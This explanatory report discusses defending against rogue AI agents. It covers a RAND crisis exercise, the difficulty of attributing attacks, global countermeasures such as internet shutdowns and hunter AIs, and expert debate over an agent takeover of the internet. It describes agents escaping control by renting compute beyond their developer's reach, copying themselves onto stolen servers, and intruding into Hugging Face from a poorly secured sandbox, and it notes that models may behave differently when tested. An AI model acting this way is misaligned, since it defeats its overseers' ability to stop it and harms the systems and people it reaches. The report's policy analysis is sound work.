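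Participants wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI system quickly, which would probably require help from AI companies because most of the experts work there. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, as well as a private channel to China and a response plan, both prepared before any crisis. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread as far as they do in the exercise's second stage.

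### What the exercise can show

RAND decided how far the agents had spread, so the participants' pessimism is poor evidence of how hard a real outbreak would be to stop. The design also influenced the main finding, that participants wanted better ways to identify attackers, because RAND withheld the attacker's identity in the first stage and asked them how to deal with the uncertainty. The conflict between their preferred responses is more informative because participants discovered it themselves.

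Smith and colleagues present the exercise as a way to explore a poorly understood problem. They set it 12 to 18 months ahead and told participants to assume that technology and world politics had otherwise changed little. RAND did not predict that such an attack would happen, and none had occurred by then.

The exercise also can't show whether the participants' proposals would work. RAND planned further runs in which, for example, participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly. If those groups made better decisions, that would be some evidence for investing in quick identification, though with only a handful of two-hour meetings, chance could explain much of the difference.

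### Why it is hard to tell who is behind an attack

Investigators usually start from traces such as internet addresses, pieces of code and the choice of targets. Attackers can disguise these by working through hijacked machines and using widely used free tools. Both spies and criminals have used one such tool, ARTEX.

AI agents make attribution harder. If investigators find an open-weight model on a hacked server, they may be able to identify the model but not the person who started it. There may be no such person if the agent spread on its own. RAND's participants therefore wanted to know both who owned the agents and whether the owner had intended the attack. They received a firm answer after a week, which seems optimistic if the owner has a reason to stay silent. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI took nine days to recognise the agents as its own.

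Officials may also have to work out whether there has been an attack at all. In November 2026 several large American computer systems failed within a few days. Microsoft's email and office services went down worldwide. On Friday 13 November the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded flights across the country for more than four hours. The following Monday, United Airlines had an outage, and a fault at JPMorgan Chase caused problems at other banks, according to CNA's *Could everything be broken?*

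Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, then discussed AI as a possible cause on Fox News. Edwards, in *DHS Says AI Could Be Responsible For Outages*, reports that Mullin was passing on a technology expert's suggestion that "super intelligence" could be responsible. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*, quotes Mullin as saying "I believe that it's the SI", which sounds more like his own opinion. Mullin described programs that rewrite code so quickly that each repair disturbs something else, which would be an accident rather than an attack by rogue agents.

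The official explanations were more ordinary. The Los Angeles Times' *Is everything just broken?* (2026) reports that an upgrade overloaded old air traffic control equipment, and that Microsoft traced its outage to a fault introduced during an earlier upgrade of its network capacity. The FAA stopped installing the routers that had led to its outage. JPMorgan blamed a software bug, while United cited a technical problem without giving its cause. The government and the companies said there was no evidence of a cyberattack, and Microsoft also ruled out AI as the cause of its outage, according to HeadTopics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott and NSA*. These explanations come from the organisations that had the failures, but they are fairly specific and differ from each other, as one would expect of unrelated faults.

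AI does seem to have contributed indirectly to one other failure that week. It had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language many websites use, which led to urgent software updates. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after these updates, including one at the National Security Agency. Using AI for defence can therefore cause outages, which people may mistake for attacks.

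Even when several failures in one week look like the work of a single attacker, they are weak evidence of an attack if ordinary faults are common. Suppose ordinary faults produce such a week 20 times as often as coordinated attacks do (an invented ratio). Without further evidence, the chance that any one of these weeks was an attack would be 1 in 21, or about 5%, so a government that treated every such week as an act of war would usually be wrong.

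### Ways to stop agents that have spread worldwide

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper by one of the researchers behind the exercise, examines what the United States could do if it knew that a rogue AI had spread around the world. Vermeer considers only measures that could work globally and that the country could take alone at short notice. He assumes an AI that can survive without human maintenance and threatens humanity or the continued existence of the US government. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, though they would probably be more useful in any less extreme case.

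The most drastic option is to set off nuclear weapons high above the ground. Each explosion would create an electromagnetic pulse that induces high voltages in wires and can burn out electronics. At its peak, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce this to about 50 volts, and large data centres may be similarly shielded.

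One explosion would produce a field close to its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. These would also damage the power grids and communications that people need, perhaps more than they would damage the AI. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war and retaliate. Vermeer thinks it is extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success could be met.

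A second option is to shut down the internet so that copies of the AI can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

| What people would shut down | How it is meant to work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Routing between networks | The largest network companies stop announcing which addresses they can reach, so most traffic has no path | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and the AI might set up other routes |
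| The domain name system | The operators of its 13 root servers switch them off, so computers eventually can't look up the numerical address behind a website's name | Stored copies keep many lookups working for about a day, and the AI could use numerical addresses directly |
| Physical connections | Crews disconnect undersea cables and the exchange points where networks meet | There are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as private lines and satellites |

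Vermeer considers the domain name system the easiest of the three to target. Twelve organisations run the root servers, nine headquartered in the United States and three in allied countries. But domain names exist mainly because people find numerical addresses hard to remember, so losing them might hinder people more than the AI. Disconnecting the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most internet traffic, but some would still get through.

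A shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services, traffic control and some industrial control systems. It would slow the spread of new copies of the AI, but it would probably slow the removal of existing copies too, because people would have to find and remove them without the internet. A shutdown would be much more useful if those people had a separate communications network, which is one of the things RAND's participants asked for.

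The third option is to release specialised programs against the rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread to the machines the AI had infected and use up their computing power on pointless calculations. "Hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Both would have to break into the infected machines, and the vermin would also slow down any useful work on them. People could build in an off switch for use after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find it first.

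The hunters would need enough freedom to defeat an AI that has no restrictions, but too much freedom could turn them into a second rogue AI. Their main advantage would be computing power, since a government could give them entire data centres while the rogue AI would have to steal what it used. Vermeer thinks specialised programs are more likely to work than the other options, but calls them highly speculative.

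He also suggests combining the options by deploying the hunters first, then shutting down the internet, and using a nuclear pulse only as a last resort. The hunters would need to go first because a shutdown would also cut them off from many of the infected machines.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and that countries should concentrate on preventing such a crisis and agreeing on joint plans beforehand. This is reasonable for the extreme case he describes, but it depends partly on his assumption that the AI is clever enough to get around most countermeasures. Weaker agents may be easier to stop. Most copies of the experimental worm from the University of Toronto, for example, relied on a model running elsewhere, so cutting off access to that model would have disabled them.

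### Preparing for less extreme emergencies

The RAND study *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025) gives broader advice that would also apply to smaller incidents. It found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. A threshold might have helped a year later, when OpenAI's staff let a test continue despite an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

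Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set rules for raising the alarm, practise them regularly and prepare ways to contain an AI system quickly. They want governments to consider mandatory incident reports and to protect employees who disclose dangers. They also want governments and developers to agree on what counts as loss of control and which signs should cause concern.

Rules for raising the alarm seem worth having even if a global crisis is very unlikely, because they take fairly few resources and would help with the kind of incident that has already happened. Drills matter too, because a rule is little use if the person on duty at night doesn't know they are allowed to stop a test.

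Detection is harder. Somani and colleagues note that it relies largely on tests before release and on monitoring by developers, but models may behave differently in tests, and an open-weight model may have nobody monitoring it. They also recommend that governments track computing resources. This could reveal an agent that rents a large amount of computing power, but it would probably miss one that runs on stolen machines. They consider firewalls and other ordinary security measures still essential, but say these may not be enough if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

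### Could a swarm of agents take over the internet?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet in six to 12 months. His essay called for the industry to slow AI development. He described a botnet, a network of AI agents linked by malicious software, that could cause billions of dollars in damage. An Associated Press report of 23 September, published in Hürriyet Daily News as *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, gives researchers' views of this forecast.

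NotPetya did about $10 billion in damage without AI, so an AI botnet could do as much without any dramatic advance. Taking over the whole internet would be very different, because it would mean getting into a vast number of separate networks and staying there while their owners tried to regain control.

Amodei pointed to the intrusion into Hugging Face. His forecast assumes that agents able to coordinate an attack on one company could soon coordinate vastly larger ones. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, suggests how this might start. An agent could rent computing power from a cloud company, so that its developer could no longer switch it off, then earn money or hack more machines to spread. He assumes that the agent could obtain suitable hardware and that the cloud company wouldn't realise what it was hosting.

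Matt Chessen of RAND relies on a more general premise, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would find some way to outmanoeuvre people. "We don't know how, but we know it's going to," he said in CBS News' *Could AI really take over the internet?* An argument without specific steps is hard to disprove, but people have little reason to accept it and defenders learn little from it about what to protect.

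Vishal Misra of Columbia University argues that the internet consists of many networks with different equipment and software, so an attacker can't seize it from one central point. RAND's view that even the US government might fail to shut down the internet supports his argument. But the same redundancy could help agents that had already spread, because people would struggle to cut them all off. Many organisations also depend on the same few suppliers, and in 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world.

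John Thickstun of Cornell University calls the idea of such models popping up around the world "completely unrealistic" for now, because the smartest ones need massive data centres. This is a strong reason to doubt a takeover by the most capable models, but a weaker one for smaller models, since researchers showed in 2026 that some open-weight models could copy themselves onto poorly defended servers. A takeover by smaller models would depend on whether they were capable enough and could find enough suitable machines.

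Critics also question whether the incidents of 2026 are a sign of a coming takeover. Misra says OpenAI's agents did what they were trained to do in a badly secured sandbox. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, blames negligence. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), he dismisses arguments that AI will destroy humanity as "sci-fi" that helps AI companies recruit. Their explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion is largely convincing but only partly reassuring, because if negligence and badly chosen rewards were enough to cause one serious intrusion, they could cause others, even if no agent ever has the goal of escaping human control.

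The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sets three conditions for an extreme loss of control, and these critics question different ones. Thickstun mainly doubts that AI systems are capable of undermining human control, while Misra and Guerrero-Saade mainly doubt that the recent incidents show a tendency to do so.

Dramatic forecasts also call for caution because, as Sulmeyer (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, publicly known cyber operations have mostly had less strategic effect than people expected. He gives three reasons for this and expects AI to change all of them, though not equally. The past record is therefore a reasonable starting point for forecasts, but it may be a poor guide to attacks by much more capable agents.

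A takeover of the entire internet by September 2027 seems unlikely, mainly because the best models need scarce hardware and nobody has yet shown that the smaller ones can survive against active defenders. A smaller attack is much more plausible. Moshe Vardi of Rice University told CBS News that an attack "doesn't have to be the whole internet to be a disaster", and he worries more about an industrial accident caused by an out-of-control AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is also sceptical of a takeover, thinks agents could in theory cut off a region's internet access by hacking a power station.

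Amodei wrote about what could happen, so he would not be proved wrong if it didn't happen in 2027. A group of agents that survived on stolen hardware for several weeks while defenders tried to remove the agents would be strong evidence for his view. If people released such agents and defenders repeatedly removed them within days, that would be good evidence against it.
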